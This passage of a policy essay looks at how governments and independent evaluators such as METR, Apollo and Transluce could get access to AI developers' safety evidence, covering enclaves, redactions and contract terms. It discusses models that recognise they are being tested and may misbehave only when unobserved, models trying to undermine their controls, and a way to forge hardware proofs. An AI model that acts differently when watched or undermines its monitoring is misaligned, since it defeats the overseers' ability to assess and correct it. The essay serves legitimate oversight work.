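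Protection slows models only slightly, so speed is not the main obstacle. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues measured the slowdown in 2025 on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On ordinary processors, protection reduced the amount of text produced per second by less than 10%. On Nvidia's H100 chips, the reduction was 4% to 8%, and it shrank as the workload grew. At 8%, a ten-day test would take about 21 hours longer. The largest models need many chips, though, so the protection must also cover the connections between them.

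Both sides still have to trust the chip manufacturer and whoever controls the building. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys that recent Intel processors use to sign their proofs. A developer that owns the server could in principle forge the proof. The server would be safer in a building that neither side can enter alone.

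An enclave also doesn't show whether the developer loaded the right model. It proves that a file with a particular fingerprint got a particular score, but someone still has to check that the company's products use the same file.

The secrecy also prevents an evaluator who sees only scores from noticing that the model misunderstood a question or that the marking program rejected a correct answer. Enclaves are therefore best for repeating a fixed test that people have already checked on other models. Somebody has to read transcripts to investigate unexpected behaviour.

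### What deeper access reveals

A secure test can still miss important risks. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

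Apollo sells evaluations and wants this access, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report also supports it. METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, none of which would be available to an evaluator who could only question the model.

Access to the reasoning matters as much as access to the model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another section on automated research, this one in Anthropic's February risk report, did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. A government that received only the conclusion could not have found these flaws.

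However, more data may not settle the matter. When METR later examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Cotra (2026) objects more broadly to talk of "verifying" safety in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it must rely on opaque judgement.

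This objection is strongest when the question is whether a model would turn against its developer. A government can much more easily check whether a developer ran a particular hacking test, how many attempts it made and what score it got. Such data are a better basis for an exchange because both sides can tell whether the developer has delivered them.

### Low scores and changed models

A low score may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and expected more effort to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The software around a model also affects its score. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said a weaker model with better software can outperform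 a stronger one.

An official should therefore read a score as the least the model can do, and can ask for results at several levels of effort. If a model solves 20% of the tasks after one day of work by the testers, 35% after five days and 36% after ten, more work by those testers with the same methods probably won't raise the score much. If it instead solves 50% after ten days, the score is still rising and the testers haven't yet found the model's limit.

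The model that testers examine may also differ from the one the public gets. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that, for o3, it gave outside testers both early versions and the final release candidates.

A released model can perform very differently from the version that was tested. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a reasoning test, scored a preview of o3 at about 76% in December 2024. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 53% at its medium setting, and OpenAI confirmed that it was a different version. Part of the difference may come from how much computing each version used per question. The released model was weaker, which is reassuring about danger, but the preview's score would have misled a customer. A safety agency has more reason to worry about a model that gains abilities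 after the test.

Fingerprints can show whether the model file has changed, but not whether the change matters. They also don't cover filters and other safeguards outside the file. For example, when Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5 in June 2026, the results of an old test of its safeguards no longer described the product.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a car or an aircraft, an AI system may recognise that it is being tested, and testers increasingly face this problem. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

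This figure weakens good behaviour as evidence, but it does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, or at all. A model can consider the possibility and then act as it would have anyway.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and then 1% of the time. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 cases, only the other 40 can reveal the problem, and testers have a 67% chance of missing it. If the model suspected a test in none of the 1,000 cases, that chance would be less than one in 20,000.

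Records of ordinary use are less vulnerable to this, because the model is doing real work. In its current assessment of OpenAI, Apollo is examining, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine their controls during internal use. But these records also contain the company's code, plans and conversations, so they are among the hardest evidence to share.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators publish

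In autumn 2026, both companies gave private evaluators unusually deep access on published terms. Those terms are useful models for a government contract, even though no government privilege was involved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators see safety information the company can't publish, then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

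Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance. EconoTimes notes that the company also decides what falls into those categories.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access isn't comparable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months.

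| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| **What the company can remove** | Non-public information in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
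| **Other limits on publishing** | No company veto | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| **What the evaluator can reveal about cuts** | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

Apollo's interview terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), limit what it can publish. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep an uncomfortable statement out of the report, although Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

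Employees outside an approved list can contact the assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

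Transluce's terms with OpenAI show how a company can be open with an evaluator and still keep the public uninformed. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind outsiders know least about, but it can't publish any results about that model. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the company's managers will read them, but no government is entitled to a copy.

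The evaluators' independence varies too. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing and workspace. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a government shouldn't count it as an outside check.

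It is too early to say which company's terms produce better reports, because OpenAI's assessors have only just started. Anthropic's have already produced one, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly.

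### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. The company refused on December 4 to supply the full version. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, said the missing material could speed up other developers, but she accepted that leaving it out "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

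The chair replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and argued that a reason not to publish something isn't a reason not to share it privately with a committee.

His logic is right, but Anthropic has a practical concern about leaks. Committee members and their staff would add a dozen or more readers, and parliamentary privilege would protect an MP who read out a secret in the Commons. It would be better for UK AISI, which already works with Anthropic on unreleased models, to read the full report first and tell the committee whether the redactions are justified and whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. MPs would then have a second opinion without receiving the secrets.

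Anthropic lost nothing that the British government had promised it when it refused, because no privilege depended on the report. Under an exchange, the government could have required access for a named official before granting anything.

### Contract terms that serve both aims

Full access should probably go to a few people from different institutions. A contract might name two specialists from the government's testing agency and one from an independent evaluator, and let all three read everything. Everyone else would see only the conclusions. None of the three should own shares in the developer or depend on it for income, and each should have to wait before joining one of its competitors.

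Those readers can't check every log, but they can check a random sample if they have a complete list to sample from. The developer could supply a list of every test run, which the readers would compare with records of how the developer used its chips. Suppose the developer left out 5% of its runs. If the readers picked 60 runs at random from the chip records and looked for each one on the list, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The developer wouldn't know in advance which runs they would pick.

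The contract should also set a minimum testing period, require the developer to describe how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and require a record of each tested version's fingerprint. A developer that later changed the model or its safeguards significantly would have to disclose the change and allow another test. Fixed tests with secret questions could run in an enclave. Records from real use would stay on the developer's premises, where the named readers could examine but not copy them.

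Anthropic's redaction categories would work well with Apollo's rule against removing a finding because it is unfavourable. However, both companies' terms give the company too much control over disputed cuts. A neutral person with access to the full text could decide disputes within a fixed time, say ten working days. The readers should also be free to say how confident they are in each conclusion and whether the published evidence alone would justify that confidence.

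METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including their scope and the reasons for them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models and approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR gave each developer a private report, then wrote a public one covering the group.

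The legal terms should promise confidentiality in writing, as *Argus Leader* makes advisable, and list the agencies that may receive the data and what each may do with it. They should require the government to warn the developer before releasing anything, so that the developer has time to object in court. Officials will want an exception for imminent danger, and the contract should define it narrowly enough that developers can predict when it applies. The terms should be public, unlike the US framework for testing new models.

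Someone also has to pay the evaluators who read the data. If the developer pays, it can choose lenient ones, and if nobody does, only well-funded nonprofits can take part. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. A government could pay evaluators directly and make a developer's privilege conditional on giving them access, so the developer would have no say over their income.
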